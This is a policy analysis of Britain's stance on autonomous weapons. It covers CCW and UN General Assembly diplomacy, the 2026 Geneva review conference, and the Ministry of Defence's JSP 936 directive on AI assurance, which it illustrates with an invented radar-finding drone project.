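States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did so without Russia, China or the United States, and Britain joined both bans. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign thought in 2022 that little in British policy should prevent Britain from joining a similar process on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would not bind Russia, but it could commit Britain and many of its allies to the same minimum standard and make it harder for any of them to lower that standard under pressure.

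Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objected to the way the government divides states into responsible and irresponsible ones. She told Computer Weekly that this division helps the government dismiss critics who raise ethical problems or ask for evidence that the weapons work. Her criticism is fair to the extent that Russian misconduct has no bearing on whether British safeguards are adequate, but it does not show that Russia would obey a treaty.

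### Norms before law

Britain would rather begin with norms (shared expectations about responsible behaviour) and technical standards. In 2024 it argued that these are the best way to identify illegal, unsafe or unethical uses and hold those responsible to account. It asked the Geneva group to work out what human involvement requires in different settings and to write standards for a weapon's whole life.

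Norms have practical advantages because parliaments need not ratify them and willing states can start without the others. Britain has taken part in several efforts to develop them. It played a prominent role in the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023 with senior representatives of 100 countries. It was also a founding member of the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of 16 nations, and had a leading part in developing NATO's AI strategy. Burt thought this focus on like-minded countries "takes little effort and is likely to pay limited dividends".

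There is only limited evidence so far that norms are faster to agree than a treaty. Britain and 51 other states agreed a joint statement in May 2023. But Britain also wanted the Geneva group to produce an authoritative account of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, together with agreed best practice, and it was still asking for one in 2024. That document needs the same consensus as a treaty. States can agree norms quickly when reluctant states stay out, but those norms then lack the universal membership that Britain demands of binding rules.

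A government could also support norms now and a treaty later, so Britain's preference for starting with norms is not a reason to rule out binding law afterwards.

### What Britain supports instead

Britain's most detailed proposal is the draft articles of March 2023. By that November, they had seven sponsors, according to the American delegate to the First Committee: the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles include measures to prevent autonomous weapons that "by their nature" no force could use in accordance with IHL, and to ensure accountability.

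The text is set out in articles like a treaty, but its sponsors did not necessarily want one. In the same speech, the American delegate called the articles the best way to make progress and said that the time was "not right" to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Britain has called the articles a "valuable outcome" that would show that rigorous principles govern these weapons.

The joint statement of May 2023 comes quite close to the two-tier idea, since it also divides weapons into a prohibited group and a controlled one. Its 52 signatories acknowledged that IHL automatically prohibits some weapons. They also wanted an appropriate level of human involvement throughout a weapon's life, and for people to remain responsible and accountable. The main difference is that Britain would prohibit only weapons it already considers illegal.

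| Part of the two-tier proposal | British position |
|---|---|
| Ban weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Agrees, but regards them as illegal already |
| Ban weapons with unpredictable effects | Requires staff to understand and control a system, but proposes no separate ban |
| Ban autonomous attacks on people | Has made no such commitment |
| Limit targets, area and duration | Accepts these limits as one form of control, without always requiring them |
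| Require supervision and the ability to step in | Decides according to the context |
| Put the rules into a binding treaty | Considers existing law sufficient |

Britain and campaigners therefore agree more on how the rules should be structured than on what they should require. Britain could probably accept a treaty that restated international humanitarian law and required context-appropriate human involvement without changing its own policy. Campaigners would gain little from such a treaty, because each government could still decide what involvement was appropriate.

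Britain has shifted somewhat on the form an agreement could take. In 2022 the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign criticised it for refusing to support work on a new CCW protocol, the convention's usual way of making law. In November 2023 Britain joined a consensus that gave the Geneva group until 2025 to draft the "elements" of an instrument, such as a definition, a list of prohibitions and rules on human control. The consensus left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or only a political declaration, so states that disagreed about a treaty could work on the same text.

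### British votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, has run a parallel discussion since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind governments, but they put pressure on the smaller CCW. Britain voted for the first two, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Britain also supported the third, the vote on which is recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

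In 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. The total does not show how Britain voted.

| Resolution | Stage and date | For | Against | Abstained | UK vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | Full Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
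| 79/62 | Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| 80/57 | Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | For |
| 2026 draft | First Committee, autumn 2026 | 163 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

None of Britain's three votes was for a ban. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. Britain's 2024 submission in response remains the fullest public explanation of the position behind its votes.

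Other delegations explained their positions before the committee vote in November 2023. The United States supported the draft because the Secretary-General's report could help the Geneva group, but it opposed any parallel process that would weaken the group's central role. Britain agreed that the CCW was the right forum. Russia held a similar view but voted against the draft, arguing that it was meant to move the subject out of Geneva. Iran abstained and complained that the draft did not clearly define the weapons in question.

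The 2025 resolution went further, calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Britain's closest military ally, had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but joined Russia in opposing this one. Britain still voted in favour. Its vote suggests that it can accept a path towards negotiations, but does not commit it to a binding result.

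### The Geneva talks of 2026

By September 2025, 42 states considered the Geneva group's working text good enough to start negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots. The group's 128 participating countries agreed their text a year later, in September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement, which AFP described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Campaigners accused leading countries of stalling.

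The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, had to decide what to do with the text. In a video message, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. About 100 countries wanted binding rules.

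Supporters of legally binding rules did not get a mandate to negotiate them. The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after five days and a final all-night session. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the chair, Julien Thöni, announced that the 128 states would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. The states must "elaborate by consensus" a text that might not be legally binding.

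Reports differ on who was responsible for the weaker result. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points to Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. Deen's "dead end" seems too strong, because the task has changed from listing possible elements to drafting an instrument. But the veto that prevented a stronger mandate in November will still apply when states try to agree on the draft.

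Britain accepted the compromise, as every party had to under the consensus rule. The result also fits fairly well with the preferences it stated in 2024, because the work stays in the CCW, proceeds by consensus, and does not oblige Britain to accept binding law at the end. It is less clear whether Britain would have accepted a mandate for a treaty if Russia and the United States had dropped their objections, and British ministers do not have to decide as long as other states use the veto.

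### Has the Burnham government changed the line?

Andy Burnham's government has not announced a change of policy. In October 2026 Stuart Anderson, a Conservative MP, asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office on 20 October that the UK "continues to promote" safe, legal and ethical development and use. Her reply, published in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), lists British co-sponsorship of a UN resolution on AI in the military domain, follow-up discussions at the UN, the REAIM process and work with NATO.

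Kumaran did not mention a treaty, autonomous weapons or the review conference that was due to open within weeks. These omissions may mean little, because she was giving a short answer to a general question. But everything on her list belongs to the approach of norms and practical cooperation that Britain already favoured, and the word "continues" also suggests that the policy had not changed.

Burnham himself has used stronger language. On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and intends to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The announced subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

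None of these subjects is specific to weapons, so a government could sign the compact and treat it as an agreement about civilian AI. If the compact did cover weapons, the principle of human oversight would raise the question of how much oversight is enough, as British policy does. The word "always" would also be hard to reconcile with making human involvement in lethal strikes optional, an idea the Financial Times reported in May 2026.

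The G20 has one advantage for Britain, which is that its members include the United States, Russia, China and India, whose participation matters most to the British argument about adversaries. But the G20 normally works through political declarations, and Russia would have to agree there too. The compact could add a promise about human control to those Britain has already made, without the binding obligations that the ICRC and about 100 states want.

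## What does JSP 936 require of a project that uses AI?

Under JSP 936, a project that uses AI has six main duties. It must assess its ethical risks, get approval at a level that matches those risks, and state where people control the system. It must also test the system in the conditions where it will operate, monitor it in service, and withdraw it if its behaviour becomes unacceptable. The Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

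The directive applies to weapons and to many other uses of AI, such as software that recognises objects in surveillance images, programs that divide tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces, and language models for human resources work. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. Staff must follow it from the moment they see that a project might use AI until the system leaves service.

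### How binding is it?

The UK Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to apply as far as they can. JSP 936 uses only "should" for some safeguards that sound basic, such as an independent check on a project's ethics.

The ministry accepts that some uses of AI cannot meet every requirement, and it lets projects adapt the rules, including those worded as "must". It calls this tailoring. A team that tailors a requirement has to assess and manage the extra risk. The directive does not list any requirements that are exempt from tailoring.

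A cover note from November 2024 loosens the rules further. It describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Staff who cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. An outsider who found a project missing a compulsory step would therefore need to see its tailoring decisions and its plan before concluding that it had broken the policy.

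### No list of forbidden systems

JSP 936 does not list acceptable or unacceptable uses of AI. The ministry's reason is that whether a system complies depends on "how it does it", not on what it does. If two teams built software for the same task, their choices about data, testing or the operator's role could mean that only one complied.

Officials accept that some ideas might be impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but they think it "much more likely" that a way exists. If the software alone cannot provide meaningful human control, they expect a project to change the wider system, for example by adding a person who approves each attack. But the directive forbids AI where the risk of being unable to assure it is too great, and requires projects to stop if they present unacceptable ethical risks.

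### An invented project

The procedure is easier to follow with an example. Suppose the RAF wants software that finds mobile air-defence radars for an armed drone. The software is a neural network, which learns from thousands of labelled images what the radar vehicles look like. It has two modes:

- In approval mode, it marks likely vehicles on a pilot's display. The pilot picks one and permits the attack.
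- In patrol mode, a commander sets an area and a time limit beforehand, and the drone attacks any matching vehicle that it finds there.

The project and all its numbers are invented, but the duties come from JSP 936.

The team first decides whether to use AI at all. Because AI can be unpredictable and opaque, the ministry wants the team to weigh it fairly against existing technology. For components with major risk or worse, staff should record their reasons and get them agreed. Here the alternative might be a conventional program that compares radar signals with a library of known types. It would be easier to check, but it would miss a radar that was switched off.

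The team must then carry out an ethical risk assessment, and repeat it if changes alter the overall risk. The team must identify everyone the system affects, which for the radar finder would include pilots, commanders, the crews of the radar vehicles, and civilians who live or drive nearby. It must assess the effects on each group in both modes, because the directive requires a separate analysis for every level of autonomy.

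The ministry distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects, so destroying an enemy radar does not count as a failure. The project team would concentrate on dangers such as a strike on a civilian lorry. It must also seek legal advice at the start of the project, well before the formal review of the weapon.

### Who approves the risk?

The assessment produces a rating that combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

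| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate | The major organisation responsible, such as the RAF, which may delegate to its business units |
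| Minor | The major organisation responsible, such as the RAF, which may delegate to its business units |

A severe rating for ethical risk would send a project such as the radar finder to the Second Permanent Secretary, even if it cost too little to need a central committee's approval.

Under JSP 936, AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, merits "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses. Such projects must go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which writes the policy, if their ethical risk "warrants top-level departmental ownership". Read literally, this requires a referral for AI in a weapon only if its risk rating is also high.

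The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how its organisations govern AI, similarly says only that novel, contentious or higher-risk applications "may" need consideration or sign-off at very senior levels, including by ministers. A team that rated the radar finder as moderate risk could arguably keep the decision inside the RAF. Senior officials would probably object to this for an armed drone, but the published wording does not rule it out.

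### Ratings that assume the safeguards work

The level of approval a project needs depends on residual risk, which the directive defines as the severity of a risk if the controls are "in place and working as intended".

Suppose the radar finder, without a pilot's check, would mark a civilian lorry as a target once in every 200 flights. In approval mode, the team expects the pilot to catch nine out of ten such mistakes, which leaves one wrongful attack in 2,000 flights. If pilots in a real battle are hurried and catch only half, the rate is one in 400, five times what the team expected. The team might have used the lower figure to justify a moderate rating when the higher one would have sent the project to a central committee. The public directive does not give the thresholds between ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how large an error would change the rating.

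One argument for using residual risk is that a rating that ignored the safeguards would describe a weapon in a form that nobody intended to use. It would also probably send nearly every weapon to the Second Permanent Secretary, who would have less time for the dangerous ones. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that people may fail to foresee some effects and that risks change, so it requires projects to manage risk throughout a system's life and to review and reassess the system's effects where necessary. Senior leaders must review the ethical risks and keep evidence for their decisions.

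These duties could reveal that pilots were missing mistakes, but only after somebody had chosen the level of approval. That happens early, when the team knows least about how well its safeguards work. The directive does not specify who assigns the rating. It recommends, but does not require, that large or ethically risky projects have an Ethics Manager and an independent check on their ethics. The manager may hold another post in the organisation, such as safety manager. JSP 936 also does not require that the approver see the rating both with and without the safeguards, which would show how much the rating depended on them.

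### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

Every major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who is accountable for the organisation's responsible use of AI. Seventeen had nominated one by October 2025, including the three armed services and Defence Equipment and Support, which buys much of their equipment.

The RAISO must ensure that projects have suitable checks and that staff have clear roles and the skills to fill them. The directive allows trade-offs between ethical risk and military effectiveness, but the RAISO must ensure that someone identifies and manages the risks of these trade-offs. Each organisation's executive board must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, supported by auditable evidence.

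If Defence Equipment and Support developed the radar finder and handed it to the RAF, both organisations' RAISOs would be involved. Defence Equipment and Support's RAISO must ensure that the RAF has established who is accountable, and the RAF's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using the software. This handover could be a valuable check, because it gives a senior person outside the development team a reason to ask awkward questions.

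The Ministry of Defence describes the RAISO's role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". RAISOs do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for deploying them, so the RAF's RAISO would not decide whether the drone is good enough to fight. RAISOs can delegate some of their responsibilities to specialists. Most risks stay at the local level unless the person in charge of a project escalates them, so the RAF's RAISO would depend heavily on what the project team chose to report.

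### Where people are involved

For every agreed context of use, the project must state where people exercise context-appropriate human involvement and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the context changes, the team must review how people exert control.

Each project therefore has to state in writing how much control is enough, which the general policy leaves open. The directive calls only for as much transparency as security allows and does not require the ministry to publish these statements, so the public may never see the one for a particular weapon.

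The team must also analyse how it has divided the work between people and software in each mode. For the radar finder, the result might look like this:

| Step | Approval mode | Patrol mode |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software | Software |
| Identify | Software, with a check by the pilot | Software |
| Track | Software | Software |
| Select | Pilot | Software |
| Authorise | Pilot | Commander, before the flight |
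| Release | Drone, on the pilot's command | Drone |
| Assess | Analyst | Analyst |

The analysis is partly meant to prove that there is no "accountability gap". The ministry explains this as meaning that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. In patrol mode, accountability is fairly easy to show because the commander's name is on the order, but control is harder because the commander never sees the vehicles that the drone will attack. The team would have to argue that the limits the commander sets, and the testing behind them, amount to control over what the drone hits.

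### The conditions in which the software works

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an AI system is designed to work. The project must define these conditions clearly and tell operators and risk owners what they are. For the radar finder, they might be daylight, light cloud, an altitude of three to eight kilometres, open country, and three named types of vehicle. Snow and towns would be outside the domain because the team had not trained or tested the software for them.

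The ministry warns that projects cannot expect AI to be reliable outside its domain and that it may still make errors inside it. Projects must therefore also restrict what the system can do, through limits such as those on space, time or function. A commander might confine the drone to a box 20 kilometres wide for 40 minutes, and the software might permit an attack only on a vehicle whose radar is transmitting. Such limits make the risk easier to estimate, since the team can count how many civilian vehicles normally pass through the box in 40 minutes.

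The operational design domain describes the conditions in which the software has been shown to work, while the commander's limits describe where the commander is prepared to use it. An attack could satisfy one and violate the other. If it snowed during the patrol, for example, the drone would still be inside the commander's box but outside its design domain.

For that reason the project must demonstrate that the software behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. For example, the radar finder might stop marking targets and alert the operator. The ministry asks teams to consider carefully whether a failing system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", meaning that it keeps working. A drone that stops attacking when it receives such inputs will rarely harm civilians, but an enemy who learned how to produce them could protect every radar in the area.

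### Hazards, data and tests

The project must carry out a hazard analysis to identify new dangers the AI introduces, including those from its data, and report them to the people responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft. It also has to consider how one system's failure might spread to others. If two drones shared their detections, for example, one might mistake a crane lorry for a radar, and the other might treat that report as confirmation of its own weak match, even though neither detection was reliable.

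The project must also analyse two kinds of attack on the software. An enemy might tamper with the training images, or paint a pattern on an ordinary lorry that makes the software mark it as a radar.

The team needs three separate sets of data. It trains the software on the training data and uses the test data to see when training has gone far enough. A different team then uses the verification data to check the result independently. The sets must be separate because a network can do very well on images it has already seen and badly on new ones. Where possible, the verification images should also come from a separate collection. If all the pictures of radar vehicles came from one sandy firing range, the software might have learned to recognise the sand, and verification images from the same range would not expose this.

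Data should also be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A balanced dataset may differ from the real world. Drilling rigs may be rare, for example, but if they look like radars, the team might need to include many more of them than a drone would normally encounter.

Testing must cover the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases. The confidence required must match the consequences of failure, but the directive gives no figure. If the radar finder made no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen civilian vehicles, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show at the same level of confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, the team would need to test about 3,000 vehicles without a mistake, and those vehicles would have to be representative of the ones the drone would meet in war.

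### Decisions that nobody can explain

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be "difficult or impossible" to explain how a neural network reached an individual decision. It argues that the system's performance is what matters, so people can learn enough about the overall risk from testing even when nobody can explain a particular output.

People already rely on some things that they understand mainly through testing, including many medicines. But an average score can hide a concentrated fault. Suppose the radar finder gets 98% of 1,000 test images right. If 15 of its 20 mistakes are among 50 images of one model of crane lorry, it is wrong about that lorry 30% of the time. The 98% figure would badly mislead a commander who relied on it to send the drone over a building site.

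The directive partly deals with this. It requires tests at the edges of the domain and recommends, but does not require, evidence of how thoroughly the tests covered it. It also recommends that a model's output come with a suitable explanation and a measure of uncertainty, in terms that users can understand. In approval mode, the pilot might see a low confidence score beside the crane lorry and look more carefully. However, the score can itself be wrong. In patrol mode nobody can read it before the missile is launched, although the team could program the drone to hold fire below a certain score.

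In JSP 936, the ministry suggests that when AI replaces an older system or a human decision, it may be enough to show performance "globally at least equivalent" to what went before. A radar finder could meet that standard by making no more mistakes overall than human pilots, yet still make them in places where a pilot never would, such as outside a hospital with an unusual generator truck. Because projects must also assess harm to each affected group, reviewers have some grounds to look beyond the overall number of mistakes.

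### Requirements that cannot be traced

In conventional safety-related software, engineers break down each requirement into smaller ones until they reach particular lines of code, then link each piece to a test. They can trace a requirement such as "do not fire outside the permitted area" to the code that enforces it, or trace the code back to the requirement.

This often fails with machine learning. The radar finder learns a rule for telling a radar from a crane during training, and that rule is spread across millions of numbers, so there may be no small set of instructions for an engineer to inspect. The ministry acknowledges that teams often lose the ability to trace requirements to the software and back, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software meets the system's requirements and increases the risk.

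Where a team cannot trace a requirement through the model, JSP 936 requires it to show that the training method and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. The team should still trace everything that can be traced. For instance, a few lines of ordinary code could enforce the permitted area by blocking the weapon outside it, whatever the neural network detects. This limits where a mistake can do harm, though it does not make the recognition more reliable.

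The ministry also treats poor traceability as a reason to prefer other technology in some cases. It repeats that projects with major or higher risks need recorded and agreed arguments for choosing AI. If problems such as poor traceability and unpredictable behaviour present too much risk, "AI must not be adopted". This is one of the firmest statements in the directive, although the people applying it must decide what level of risk is too high.

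### After the drone enters service

After approval, the project must monitor the system's performance at an "appropriate" rate. It must also monitor the surroundings at an "appropriate" rate to check that the system is still inside its operational design domain. If the software helps with important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should also check its output. A pilot might do this in approval mode, but in patrol mode nobody can check each target before a strike.

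Performance in war is hard to measure. A camera may show that the drone hit a vehicle without showing what the vehicle was. The RAF would need to investigate a sample of attacks and give the results to people who can correct the software, some of whom might work for the supplier. The ministry recommends that contracts address long-term support and access to data and algorithms. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that British contracts need redesigning to fit the way AI works.

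After each update, the team must test the old abilities as well as any new ones. Retraining the radar finder to recognise a fourth type of vehicle, for example, might make it worse at recognising the first three, a problem that engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

If a system in service behaves outside its acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, the force must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Development or deployment must also stop safely if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. One mistaken attack would not necessarily trigger withdrawal, because the ministry accepts individual errors in some systems if the overall outcome is acceptable. Whether it did would depend largely on the bounds the team set before the drone entered service. The directive does not specify who would order the withdrawal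 or how quickly, which could matter a great deal if the RAF were relying on the drone during a war.

### Part 2 and the two-year review

According to the November 2024 version of Part 1, a second part would give practical guidance, including a framework for the ethical risk assessment and more detail on the RAISO's role. No full Part 2 appears to be public. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of cards on military AI ethics, lists a Part 2 risk assessment toolkit as currently unavailable to the general public. The toolkit may well explain where a moderate risk becomes a major one.

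The ministry was already putting Part 1 of JSP 936 into practice by May 2024. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) name the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency among the organisations furthest ahead. The ministry also undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. Version 1.1 still appears to be the latest public text in December 2026. Officials may have reviewed it and left it unchanged, or they may have changed it internally, since the Ministry of Defence's *Joint Service Publication (JSP)* page says that not all such documents are published.

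The nearest thing to public guidance is the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the Defence AI Centre issued in early 2026. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook has templates for "model cards", which are short records of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits, and for "system cards", which do the same for the larger system around the model. The radar finder's model card might include a warning that the model often mistakes one kind of crane lorry for a radar, while the system card would record whether a pilot checks its output. The handbook also sets out the assurance process, including the evidence teams need and how to escalate a problem. Its material on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

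## Have the rules been followed in practice?

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) has appointed the officers that JSP 936 calls for and has begun collecting their annual statements. The public record does not show whether any particular weapon has met the directive's requirements. Most of the evidence comes from the ministry itself, which has an interest in being seen to follow the rules. The rest comes mainly from campaigners, journalists and think tanks, who depend largely on what officials publish or have to release under freedom of information law.

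### The ministry's report on itself

The fullest account is *Laying the Groundwork*, the October 2025 report on the Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs) in 17 defence organisations. The Ministry of Defence based it on statements in which the organisations assessed their own governance of AI. Every statement is supposed to be supported by auditable evidence, but the public report includes none of that evidence and only a couple of short quotations from the statements. The report is therefore good evidence of what the organisations told the ministry about their procedures, but much weaker evidence that the procedures work.

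More than half of the organisations said they had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a few said they had set up their own AI centres. Some reported adapting a central assurance framework to their work, and the ministry had written a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. A minority said they were not yet using AI. The ministry thought most organisations had a good understanding of where they used AI, although their RAISOs were still developing ways to track it.

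The Ministry of Defence was also fairly frank about weaknesses, describing its progress as at a "formative stage". The biggest challenge identified in every statement was the supply of suitably qualified and experienced staff. In some organisations, technical experts supported the RAISO on top of their main jobs. Staff still had to turn the general policy into guidance for particular uses. Organisations wanted more consistent contract terms, and some knew too little about AI to judge what suppliers were offering them.

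These admissions deserve more weight than the report's praise for the "powerful foundation" that the RAISOs had laid, because the ministry had little reason to invent them, although an organisation that wants more staff does have a reason to stress a shortage. The shortage matters for weapons because JSP 936 relies on the people who are in short supply. For example, an organisation with only one team able to work on neural networks would have to borrow a second team for the independent check, hire a contractor or tailor the requirement.

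The ministry also concluded that the level of governance "matches the level of AI activity". Outsiders cannot check this, because the report does not give the number of projects at each level of ethical risk, of compulsory requirements that teams tailored, or of projects refused or stopped. Its summary promises action on "the report's recommendations", but the published text has no list of recommendations. RAISOs must provide a statement every year, so a second round in 2026 should let the ministry show whether the gaps have narrowed.

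### Buying AI in a hurry

The rules are especially hard to follow when forces need equipment quickly. In May 2024 officials consulted the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, made up mostly of outside experts, about Urgent Capability Requirements, a fast route for buying equipment. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), the officials wanted to decide how to balance speed against assurance before AI appeared in such purchases.

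Participants found no easy answer. A quick purchase leaves less time for testing, which makes it harder to measure how predictable a system is. One suggestion was to compensate by making the system easier to explain, but that would be difficult with a neural network. One participant also questioned giving up robustness and reliability for speed. Others warned that ethical risk assessments could become a "tick-box exercise" and that commanders would need more than a basic training package.

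Ministers have since given priority to speed in at least one case. They gave Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development) £100 million and "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", as Drone Wars UK reported in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). The quoted words do not mention JSP 936, so they do not show that the taskforce may ignore it. But if the exemptions let a project with major ethical risk bypass the central committees, that project would need another route to the same scrutiny.

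### The Ethics Advisory Panel

The panel was the Ministry of Defence's main source of outside advice on the ethics of AI. The ministry set it up in 2021 to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge". It could criticise draft policies and case studies, but it had no formal place in the ministry's governance and no power to make decisions, so it could not stop a project.

The panel's advice shaped the ethical principles of 2022 but not the policy on autonomous weapons published alongside them. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's later assurance that weapons fell within the panel's remit.

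Paul Lincoln, the Second Permanent Secretary, chaired the panel in January 2024, when the Ministry of Defence (2024) listed its members. Whoever holds that post also approves the riskiest AI projects. Although this meant that the official receiving the panel's advice also ran its meetings, he was the one best placed to act on it.

The members held a wider range of views than this arrangement might suggest. They included Richard Moyes, who runs the campaign group Article 36, and Nick Colosimo, a senior engineer at BAE Systems, which is developing the Brontanax combat drone. An industry engineer can tell officials what is technically possible, but the engineer's employer may gain or lose from the rules under discussion. Officials had earlier discussed publishing members' conflicts of interest, and at the May 2024 meeting they committed to compiling them.

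At first the panel worked largely in private. In March 2021 it discussed whether the principles would restrict the armed forces' "freedom of action", but officials blacked out parts of that discussion before releasing the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021). In August 2023 the ministry was still refusing to publish the panel's minutes, papers and terms of membership. Drone Wars UK obtained documents under freedom of information law and revealed in *Military AI* (2023) that independent members had repeatedly asked for more openness.

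The ministry changed its position within weeks. In September it agreed to publish the minutes of future meetings and to work towards a transparency report, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that pressure from members and campaigners helped. The later minutes give a reasonable idea of the arguments but leave most points unattributed, so a reader cannot tell whether a warning came from one member or all of them.

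The panel met for the eleventh time on 3 December 2025, more than nine months after its previous meeting. It has averaged a little over two meetings a year over five years, while the ministry promises "several" on its web page. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) give no direct reason for the gap, but an official explained that defence had undergone a major reorganisation since February and that the panel's future chair was still unconfirmed. The chief scientific adviser, Tim Dafforn, chaired in the meantime. Members asked to meet more often, and the secretariat promised to plan regular meetings.

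Officials used the December meeting to test ideas for updating the 2022 policy. One point in the discussion was that a new text should consider the ethical risks of *not* using AI. Panel members also wanted better ways for a person to disagree with a machine. Some thought the Strategic Defence Review had missed an opportunity by paying too little attention to Britain's part in shaping law and norms.

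That meeting may have been the panel's last. Later in 2026, Drone Wars UK reported that the ministry had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, though the ministry's page about the panel does not mention a replacement. The new name is weak evidence for Drone Wars UK's suggestion that the ministry prefers experts to ethics, since a group of experts may include ethicists and the old panel was also made up largely of experts. It would be more useful to know whether the new group includes a critic such as Moyes and whether the ministry will publish its minutes.

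### The Digital Targeting Web

The largest practical test of the policy may be the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network of sensors, decision-makers and weapons. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, says the government promised a basic working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Officials want forces to sense, decide and attack "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030.

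General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired officer who helped write the Strategic Defence Review, described the idea to MPs in July 2026, in evidence quoted by Drone Wars UK. Information from satellites, aircraft, ships, mobile phones and other sources would flow into a database and a secure cloud "managed by AI" and "supervised by clever people". The system would help find, identify, select and rank targets, and suggest which weapons to use against them. An armed drone might be one of those weapons.

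The British standard does not clearly cover such a network, because it applies to weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Suppose that one program identifies a radar, another ranks it as the top target, and a missile flies to the coordinates it receives. No single part does all three things, but together they do. The ministry could treat the whole chain as one weapon system, which would fit the purpose of the policy, or it could treat the software as an aid to decisions and the missile as an ordinary missile. JSP 936 would cover the AI in either case, but the specific British promise that weapons will not attack without adequate human involvement does not apply to software that isn't part of a weapon.

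The ethics panel discussed decision-support software at its December 2025 meeting. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told members that a false output from such software does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. According to the Ministry of Defence, the discussion then turned to how software used earlier in an operation can have an "invisible" influence on a later targeting decision. One participant suggested that future doctrine could consider how to record each time AI informed a smaller decision, and who checked it.

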